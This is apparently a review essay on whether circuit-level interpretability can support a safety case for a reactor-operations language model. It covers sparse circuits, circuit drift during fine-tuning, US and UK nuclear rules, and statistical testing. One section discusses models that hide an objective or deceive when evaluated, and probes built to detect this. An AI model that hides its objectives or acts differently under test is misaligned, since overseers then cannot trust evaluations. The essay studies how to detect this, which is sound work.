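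The 60% threshold is also strict. A neuron that averages 1.5 on biomedicine and 0.5 on each of the other subjects is three times as active on biomedicine, but its biomedicine share is only 50%. Han and colleagues, who chose neurons by their effect on answers instead of their activity, found damage specific to particular kinds of reasoning. So the result is mainly evidence against using activity to identify a subject's neurons.

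Armstrong and colleagues think that domains separate only when their training texts use different tokens. In their view, biology and physics questions share most of their English, so training on either keeps changing the same parameters. This is plausible, but they compared finished models and didn't test the explanation by varying the training. Masking gives some indirect support, since it forced biology apart from other English text but worsened performance on the subjects closest to biology.

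### Training for small circuits

Reserving parameters for a field doesn't make it easier to follow how they work. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, addressed this by limiting the number of connections. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places.

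They trained the models on Python code and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. On average, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. One circuit closes a piece of quoted text with the right mark, single or double, using 12 nodes and nine connections:

1. One neuron in the first MLP block detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
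2. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second signal to the end of the text.
3. The sign of the copied signal decides which closing mark the model predicts.

A second circuit detects whether a list is nested inside another by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the full model would fail on long nested lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure is strong evidence that the researchers understood the mechanism.

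For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with learned translations between the two, but describe those results as preliminary. None of the 20 tasks requires knowledge of a field like reactor safety.

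Even in sparse models, most of the nonzero weights remain unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a rule for when its absence matters. They accepted a rule only if it held up on new text, which happened for 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models and 10% in a sparse model trained on stories, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. These rules predict when a weight matters but don't explain what it contributes.

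### When fine-tuning moves a circuit

In a method called locate-then-update, researchers find the circuit for a task and then fine-tune only its parts, hoping to leave other abilities alone. This works only if the circuit found before training is still the important one afterwards. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, checked by extracting circuits repeatedly while they fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They measured movement by

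distance = Σ |effect of an edge before training − its effect now|

where the sum runs over all edges and the effects are scaled to make tasks comparable. They also measured stability, the correlation between circuits extracted from two samples of the same task. These are results for Mistral-7B, with distances in units of 0.00001:

| Task | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP | Stability, attention | Stability, MLP |
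|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a repeated sequence | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reverse a list | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Facts (FEVER) | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Facts (zsRE) | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Attention parts moved more than MLP parts, and circuits for skills moved more than circuits for facts. Circuits moved even on a task where the model already scored above 85%.

Some of this movement may be noise. Where stability is low, two samples give different circuits even without training between them, and these cases also show the largest distances. But noise can't easily explain all of the movement, because attention parts in the zsRE task moved further than MLP parts in the repeated-sequence task, although the two were about equally stable. A fair baseline would be the distance between two circuits extracted from the same unchanged model.

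To test whether the original circuit helped, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned only its 800 weight matrices and compared the result with fine-tuning 800 random ones with the same mix of attention and MLP. Both did better than fine-tuning everything, but the circuit had no substantial advantage over the random choice. A circuit extracted after a trial run of fine-tuning did better on arithmetic. This suggests that the original circuit lacked an advantage because it was out of date, rather than because circuits are useless as guides.

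The results are slightly better for factual knowledge. A model trained to forget hazardous biology got 73.6% of the questions wrong after circuit-guided training and 71.6% after random selection. Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage to MLP parts moving more slowly. The two-point gap is weak evidence for that explanation, but the distances in the table also support it.

### Parts that hold a compromise

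A component's role can also depend on which tasks the model had to balance during training. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for attention heads whose removal makes a model better at a task without fine-tuning. They switched off each head in turn, took the ten whose removal helped most, and tried every combination of up to three. They tested the best combination on new questions. Accuracy rose for all 12 model-task pairs, by 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points. The largest gain was in arithmetic, where SmolLM3 went from 70.4% to 83.5%.

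Nguyen and colleagues base their explanation on a small attention model trained on two conflicting tasks. Suppose an input is either 1 or −1. Task A requires the model to ignore the input, and task B requires a weight of 2 on it. Training equally on both produces a weight of 1, with a squared error of 1 on each task. They proved that, under their conditions, training puts this compromise into one head. Removing that head reduces the error on task A to 0 but raises the error on task B to 4.

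Further training on task A alone would push the weight towards zero. An analyst who had marked the head as harmful to task A would then find that removing it makes no difference. Fine-tuning a general chat model on reactor answers also changes the balance between tasks, so it could alter a head's role in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that this mechanism produced the gains in the large models.

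Lee's unit 560 may be an example of this. Silencing it slightly raised the BLEU score, which might mean that the unit is used for some other kind of text and interferes with answers about reactors.

### Where a LoRA model keeps what it learned

None of these experiments tracked circuits through LoRA training. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned every parameter, and Nguyen and colleagues did no fine-tuning. But LoRA freezes the original weights, so everything that Lee's fine-tuning added is in the small matrices B and A, and removing them restores the original Gemma exactly.

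Gemma had almost certainly been trained on text about reactors before Lee fine-tuned it, so the added matrices hold only what fine-tuning changed, not all of the model's knowledge of reactors. Roland and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training LoRA matrices on top of a model that had not been trained on any documents from the four restricted fields. Those matrices separated the fields about as well as the built-in modules did, although they interfered with one another when several were active.

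Frozen weights can also function differently after tuning, because corrections in earlier layers change their input. A circuit found in the original Gemma could therefore be wrong for the tuned copy. An engineer could check by extracting the circuit from both models with the same prompts, then comparing the difference between the two circuits with the difference between circuits extracted from one model with two sets of prompts.

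LoRA also allows a sharper test of Lee's claim. The engineer could switch off the corrections in the last layer only and measure the lead of "steam" over "electricity" for the high-pressure pump. If fine-tuning increased that lead and the increase remains, it came from earlier layers, and the changes in the six units are mostly a by-product. The engineer should also test the model with only the last layer's corrections switched on, because corrections trained together may not work separately.

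Such a test would show where the change is, but not how it works. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* that switching off five attention heads can reduce a model's performance at a skill such as mathematics by up to 60%, with little effect on unrelated tasks. But when they kept the heads for a skill and switched off most of the others, the model did poorly. Similarly, an engineer who traced the reactor facts to the corrections in layers 8 to 12 would know what to remove, but not how those layers get from "high-pressure" to "steam", or when they would get it wrong.

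## What a safety assurance case would require

Before a nuclear plant could use a language model in its control room, its owner would have to show that the model is safe enough for a particular job. Lee argues that this requires evidence from inside the model because US nuclear regulations require engineers to be able to trace a system's logic, but the regulation Lee cites contains no such requirement. A circuit could still support a safety argument, but mostly in parts of the argument that Lee doesn't emphasise.

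### Verification, validation and reproducibility

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, while validation means checking that the specification suits the system's intended use. A result is reproducible if another team can repeat the work and get the same result.

Suppose the specification is the German rule for switching from the emergency procedures to the severe accident guidelines (a core above 336°C for more than 10 minutes, or a dose rate above its limit). A model that always applied this rule correctly would pass verification. At a Finnish plant it would fail validation, because Finnish staff use different criteria. (Germany closed its last power reactors in 2023, so the rule is now only a convenient example.)

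If another team reran Lee's released code and saw the same small drop in BLEU, that would show that the result is reproducible, but not whether the model's answers follow the rule or whether the rule is right for the plant.

Lee blurs these ideas by writing that verifying the model's reliability now means validating the integrity of its circuits. An intact circuit can reliably produce a wrong answer. One of Lee's units may have done so when the model named a Swedish agency that appears to be invented.

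Before anyone can verify a language model's behaviour, someone also has to specify what that behaviour should be. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy's report for the UK nuclear regulator, describes current AI applications as generally lacking such a specification. Lee's 1,304 question-and-answer pairs give examples of good answers, but they don't specify what the model should do when a reading is missing or two instruments disagree.

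### What the US rules require

The regulation Lee relies on most is Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal energy regulations (10 CFR 50), which covers quality assurance for nuclear plants. In Lee's paraphrase, it requires a documented design basis, comprehensive testing, and "full traceability of a system's logic and behavior".

The last part isn't in the text, which is available on eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. The word "traceable" occurs once, in Criterion VIII, which covers materials and parts. It requires plant staff to be able to match an item such as a valve to its records, for instance by serial number, so that nobody installs the wrong one.

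The rest of the paraphrase is closer to the original. Criterion III requires measures to translate the design basis correctly into specifications, drawings and procedures. People other than the original designers must then check the design, though they may work for the same organisation. They can use design reviews, alternative calculations or a suitable test programme. If they check a particular design feature only by testing, they must test a prototype under the most adverse design conditions. Criterion XI also requires written test procedures with acceptance limits.

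Appendix B therefore allows testing to verify a design, but requires more of the tests than Lee's evaluation provides. Lee took the evaluation questions from the same documents as the training questions and set no acceptance limit. Adverse conditions for a language model might include contradictory readings, unfamiliar abbreviations and hurried questions that leave out half the information.

Circuits may be more useful under Criterion XVI of the same regulation, which covers corrective action and is reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50*. It requires the plant to determine the cause of a significant failure and prevent a repeat. If a model gave dangerous advice about a pump, the engineers would need to know whether it had learned a false fact, failed to retrieve a true one or misread the question. Each fault would need a different repair, and a correct circuit could help the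 engineers identify which one had occurred.

Lee also cites a technical standard, IEEE 7-4.3.2, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guide that endorses it. The standard sets minimum requirements for the design and function of computers and other programmable devices in a plant's safety systems (IEEE, 2016). The guide is Regulatory Guide 1.152, *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants*. Its stated aims are reliable function, good design quality and a secure environment for development and operation.

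Both documents concern devices such as a controller that starts the High-Pressure Coolant Injection pump. An assistant that answers engineers' questions may not count as part of a safety system. If it did, the developer would also have to meet the standard's other requirements, and a map of neuron activity would be at most a small part of the evidence.

These rules may also change. In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting plant owners choose an updated, internationally aligned quality-assurance standard. ANS's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* describes it as a "streamlined" appendix that would be an alternative to the existing one.

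### Regulators on AI in 2025 and 2026

US and British regulators think their existing frameworks can accommodate AI. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reports that an NRC official said in February 2025 that there were few consensus standards for AI, and called the safety and engineering principles already used to license plants a "perfect starting point". The NRC reports that it reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides and found the framework "generally sufficient", though some areas could need clarification. An assessment described by Nuclear Engineering International found the guides on safety-related software adequate for AI, but suggested that complementary guidance may be needed.

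A framework can be sufficient even if nobody yet knows how to satisfy it with a language model. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), summarises research ONR commissioned, which found no suitable way so far to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. The research also found that plants could use AI alongside other technology in many applications. ONR sees signs that careful design of the surrounding system may allow an adequate safety demonstration in some cases, but stresses that this is not a formal regulatory position.

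ONR and its partners examined two uses of AI to interpret images. They concluded that a model trained for one task, such as finding defects in radiographs, can be easier to validate than a generative model with many uses, because a person can check the result against the same image. Lee's model covers a narrow subject, but it is still generative, so an operator can ask it anything about reactors and it can answer in any words.

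*OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes another exercise, in which experts prepared a mock safety case for AI that monitors a plant in real time. Such exercises let regulators and developers find gaps in an argument before a real plant depends on it.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide it into claims, arguments and evidence. (The first author is not the Lee of the reactor study.) For the switch to the severe accident guidelines, a simple version would be:

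| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant correctly decides when staff should switch |
| Evidence | Its answers to a random sample of questions, marked against the rule |
| Argument | The sample resembles the questions that operators will ask, so the error rate in the test predicts the error rate in use |

A safety case needs an argument connecting its evidence to the claim that the system is safe, and this argument is easy to leave out. Lee's study provides evidence that silencing six units makes the answers slightly less like the reference answers. To conclude that the model's advice is safe, Lee would need to argue that the units produce correct answers, or that monitoring them would catch wrong ones. The experiments don't establish either.

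Lee, Zhu and colleagues list seven families of evidence: a model's internal mechanisms, empirical tests, comparisons with other systems, expert judgement, formal methods, field data and evidence from models. A circuit is therefore one kind of evidence that could support a step in the argument. In the example, that step could be the inference from the sampled questions to untested ones. If the model compares the temperature with 336°C however the question is worded, results from one wording are a better guide to results from another.

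Traditional safety cases depend less on this kind of evidence because engineers design each component to a specification and know how it behaves. Developers discover many of a language model's abilities only after training it. An outside supplier may also update the model in ways the plant owner can't control, so the safety case may no longer apply to the model in use. The owner could avoid this by running a fixed copy of an open-weight model such as Gemma.

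### Behavioural tests and hidden properties

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make the strongest case for examining a model's internals. They argue that a model that hides an objective whenever it is evaluated produces the same test results as a model without that objective, so more tests of the same kind can't distinguish the two.

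They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence doesn't justify the step to the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They also accept that behavioural tests are enough for many purposes:

| Claim | Are behavioural tests enough? | Is internal evidence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias, or robustness | Yes | No |
| The model has a capability | Yes | No |
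| The model has no hidden objective | No | Yes |
| The model does not deceive | No | Yes |

Some researchers object that good behavioural tests and a safety case can give usable estimates of risk, as they do for aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu agree for narrow claims, but reply that aircraft failures are comparatively well understood and that physics limits the conditions in which aircraft operate, while frontier AI has no such limits. A reactor assistant is somewhere in between, because physics limits the temperatures an operator could report but not the ways of asking about them.

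Another objection is that interpretability is too immature to carry regulatory weight. Seth and Sankarapu partly accept this too, and propose voluntary trials instead of a legal requirement. They cite an experiment in which teams with interpretability tools did much better at finding hidden objectives than a team without access to the data. Because the teams also differed in access, the tools may explain only part of the difference. They also cite work in which probes separated honest from deceptive answers with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. Barez and colleagues are more cautious, and consider it unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss.

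In the proposed trials, a developer would support a claim about a model with three kinds of internal evidence:

1. A probe that predicts from the activations whether the relevant behaviour is in play, with an AUROC of at least 0.95.
2. Components whose ablation changes the behaviour by at least 1.5 standard deviations.
3. A comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during the relevant training.

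An independent verifier would repeat each analysis and publish the results, including failures. Seth and Sankarapu hope that agreement among the three analyses will make up for the weaknesses of each.

That works only if the methods don't share a weakness. Lee's study already contains rough versions of the second and third methods, an ablation and a comparison before and after training. The first could be a probe that detects questions about severe accidents, but detecting them might be easy if they all contain the abbreviation SAMG. All three results could then reflect the topic of the question, without showing that the model compares temperatures or times. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge more generally that a result can be reproducible without correctly explaining the mechanism.

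### What a circuit adds for domain knowledge

Knowing when to switch to the severe accident guidelines is a capability, and by Seth and Sankarapu's own table, behavioural tests can establish that a model has it. If the assistant correctly answers thousands of varied questions, tracing the answers to six units wouldn't make them any more correct.

An operator needs the assistant to have the capability and also not to fail in conditions that nobody tested. The second requirement is a claim of absence, but it concerns ordinary mistakes rather than concealment. If the model behaves the same way in tests and in use, random testing can put an upper bound on how often it makes such mistakes.

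A circuit can help people find tests they might not otherwise think of. In many severe accidents, the core overheats and the dose rate rises. If all the test questions come from such cases, both parts of the German rule give the same answer, and a model that uses only the dose rate would pass every test. It would fail when the core has been at 350°C for 15 minutes but little radiation has reached the monitor. An analyst who found no path from the temperature to the answer would know to try that case.

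A careful tester would also find this mistake by varying temperature and dose separately, without knowing the model's internals. The circuit is more valuable when nobody would guess the mistake. The best example so far is Gao and colleagues' prediction that models would fail on long nested lists, though they derived it from a small model built to be easy to read.

Finding circuits for domain knowledge helps much less in detecting hidden objectives. A model could contain a perfect circuit for the German rule and a separate mechanism that overrides it in certain circumstances, and finding the circuit would not rule out the override. If the assistant used a frontier model that might behave differently when tested, the safety case would need separate evidence about that possibility.

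### How many questions are enough?

Suppose a model answers *n* independent questions without a mistake. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Questions answered without a failure | Upper limit on failure rate |
|---|---|
| 101 | 2.9% |
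| 261 | 1.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Lee held back 20% of the 1,304 pairs for evaluation, or about 261. About 101 of these would come from the document on severe accidents. Even a perfect score on all 261 would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 1.1%. At 20 questions a day, that rate could mean a wrong answer every four or five days, compared with one every 500 days at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

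Lee didn't count correct answers, so the real figure is unknown. One failure in 261 would raise the limit to about 1.8%. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000 with one failure, a tester would need about 47,000 questions, compared with 30,000 with no failures.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Lee generated them from passages of about 800 characters, so several may test the same fact. If the 261 questions fell into 52 groups, and the questions in each group always passed or failed together, they would count as only 52 questions, and the limit would be 5.6%.

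A low average error rate can hide complete failure on a rare subject. If 1% of the questions concern the switch, and the model gets all of those wrong and all the others right, it still has a 7% chance of a perfect score on 261 random questions. A safety case for the switch therefore needs a separate test with questions about the switch.

Small errors in a threshold are hard to catch even then. Suppose a model has learned 340°C instead of 336°C. Suppose also that the tester draws the temperature at random from 200 to 1,000°C, the duration from 0 to 60 minutes, and the dose rate from zero to twice its limit. The model gives a wrong answer only if the temperature falls in the 4-degree gap, the duration is above 10 minutes and the dose rate is below its limit. The probability is

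(4/800) × (50/60) × (1/2) ≈ 0.2%

or about 1 in 480. The model would have a 58% chance of passing 261 such questions. A single question about 338°C for 15 minutes at a low dose rate would catch the error. Random questions are needed to estimate the failure rate, and targeted ones to find failures like this.

The same arithmetic applies to a circuit's agreement with the model. Current proofs don't cover models of this size, so an engineer who wanted to rely on the circuit at a level of 1 in 10,000 would need about 30,000 comparisons between the two.

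The circuit has a practical advantage because software can compare it with the model without knowing the right answers. If an expert takes two minutes to mark each answer, marking 30,000 answers takes 1,000 hours. For the German rule, though, software can also calculate the right answers, so ordinary testing takes little work. Comparing the circuit with the model would save more work on questions that only experts can mark, but the engineer would still need other evidence that the circuit's answers are right.

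### A standard for one claim

The standard below is a synthesis of the requirements in Appendix B, Seth and Sankarapu's proposal and the tests of circuits described earlier. No regulator has endorsed it. It applies to one claim about a frozen copy of Lee's tuned model, with randomness switched off:

When a prompt says that a plant uses the German rule and gives the core temperature, its duration and the dose rate relative to the limit, the model answers "yes" if staff should switch and "no" otherwise. It decides by comparing the readings with the rule's thresholds. Its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 for readings in the ranges given above and for a written set of English question forms. The claim does not cover prompts with missing or contradictory readings.

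| Requirement | Test for this claim | Meaning of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Precise claim and input range | Write both down, with acceptance limits, before testing | No result can clearly count against the claim |
| Correct content | An expert checks the rule against the plant's own guidelines, and software marks at least 30,000 random answers | The rule is wrong, or the model doesn't follow it reliably |
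| Traced steps | Find where the model represents "overheated", "high dose" and "switch", and how they connect | There is a list of parts but no explanation of the decision |
| Held-out interventions | Predict the effect of swapping each step's value on new cases, then make the swaps | The explanation fits only the examples used to find it |
| Null models | Repeat the analysis on the original Gemma, on a copy trained with mismatched answers, and on random parts of similar size | The method may find a circuit even if the model doesn't use the rule |
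| Rival circuits | Search with other methods and random seeds, then test cases where the resulting circuits disagree | Only predictions shared by all the surviving circuits are usable |
| Stability under paraphrase | Have operators write new questions in their own words, including lists and abbreviations | The claim holds only for a narrower set of wordings |
| Independent replication | A second team repeats the work with its own code and questions | The result may depend on the first team's choices or mistakes |
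| Repetition after updates | Test the changed model again before using it | The evidence supports only the old version |

If the model gives wrong answers, the plant shouldn't use it for this job. If the answers are right but the steps, interventions or null models fail, the owner could still use the test results to claim a low failure rate on questions like those tested, but would have to drop the claim about how the model reaches its answers.

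The two numbers in the survey's summary of the German rule aren't enough to check the content, because the summary leaves open whether the 10 minutes start again if the temperature dips below 336°C for a few seconds. An expert would have to answer that from the plant's own guidelines. If the guidelines don't settle it either, there is not yet a right answer for the model to give.

The acceptance limits for the circuit are harder to choose than the failure rate. For the swaps, a reasonable minimum would be 300 new cases, all with the predicted result, which would limit the rate of wrong predictions to about 1%. That limit is 100 times higher than the one claimed for the answers, so the swaps would support the explanation but could not replace the 30,000 questions. The cases should include swaps that separate an intermediate step from the final decision.

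Replication is stricter here than in Seth and Sankarapu's proposal, where the verifier follows the developer's published code. Rerunning the code would catch an invented or miscopied number, but a programming error would give the same wrong result again. In Lee's case, a second run would edit the same tensor and wouldn't reveal whether the six units are neurons or output coordinates. A team that wrote its own code would have to determine which they are before starting.

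ONR points out that not every update needs complete revalidation, and recommends a proportionate assessment of what a change affects. The 30,000 questions are quick enough to repeat after any change to the model, the prompt or the software. Searching for a circuit takes longer, but further training can move circuits, so whenever the weights change, the owner should either repeat the search or stop relying on the old circuit. Moving the model to another plant would also require a new check of the rule, even if the weights stayed the same.

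Lee proposes a less demanding form of monitoring, in which engineers record the normal activity of key circuits and look for deviations. This might detect an unusual input or a corrupted copy of the model. But a change in activity is poor evidence of a change in the answers, as Lee's unit 890 suggests. The model might also confidently apply the wrong threshold without triggering an alarm.

Lee also suggests a dashboard that shows operators which circuits are active while the model gives advice. ONR warns that too much trust in AI can lead to errors, and a light labelled "procedural logic" could lead operators to trust the advice without good reason. It would be more useful to tell them that the temperature reading is missing or that the question falls outside the tested range.

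How much of the standard a plant should require depends on what the model is used for. ONR's route map (2026) compares the risk of deployment with the AI's autonomy and the consequences of its failure. Lee suggests using circuit activity in operator training and in decision support during plant incidents. An instructor could correct a wrong answer about the switch in a training simulator, but staff may have little time to notice one during an accident.

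Adelard recommends considering the whole system before the AI component. For this claim, that leads to a much simpler design, in which a few lines of ordinary code apply the German rule to readings taken directly from the instruments. Engineers can verify that code completely. The language model could then explain the result, with the calculated decision displayed separately. The explanation could still mislead someone, so it would need testing, but the decision would no longer depend on a circuit inside the model.
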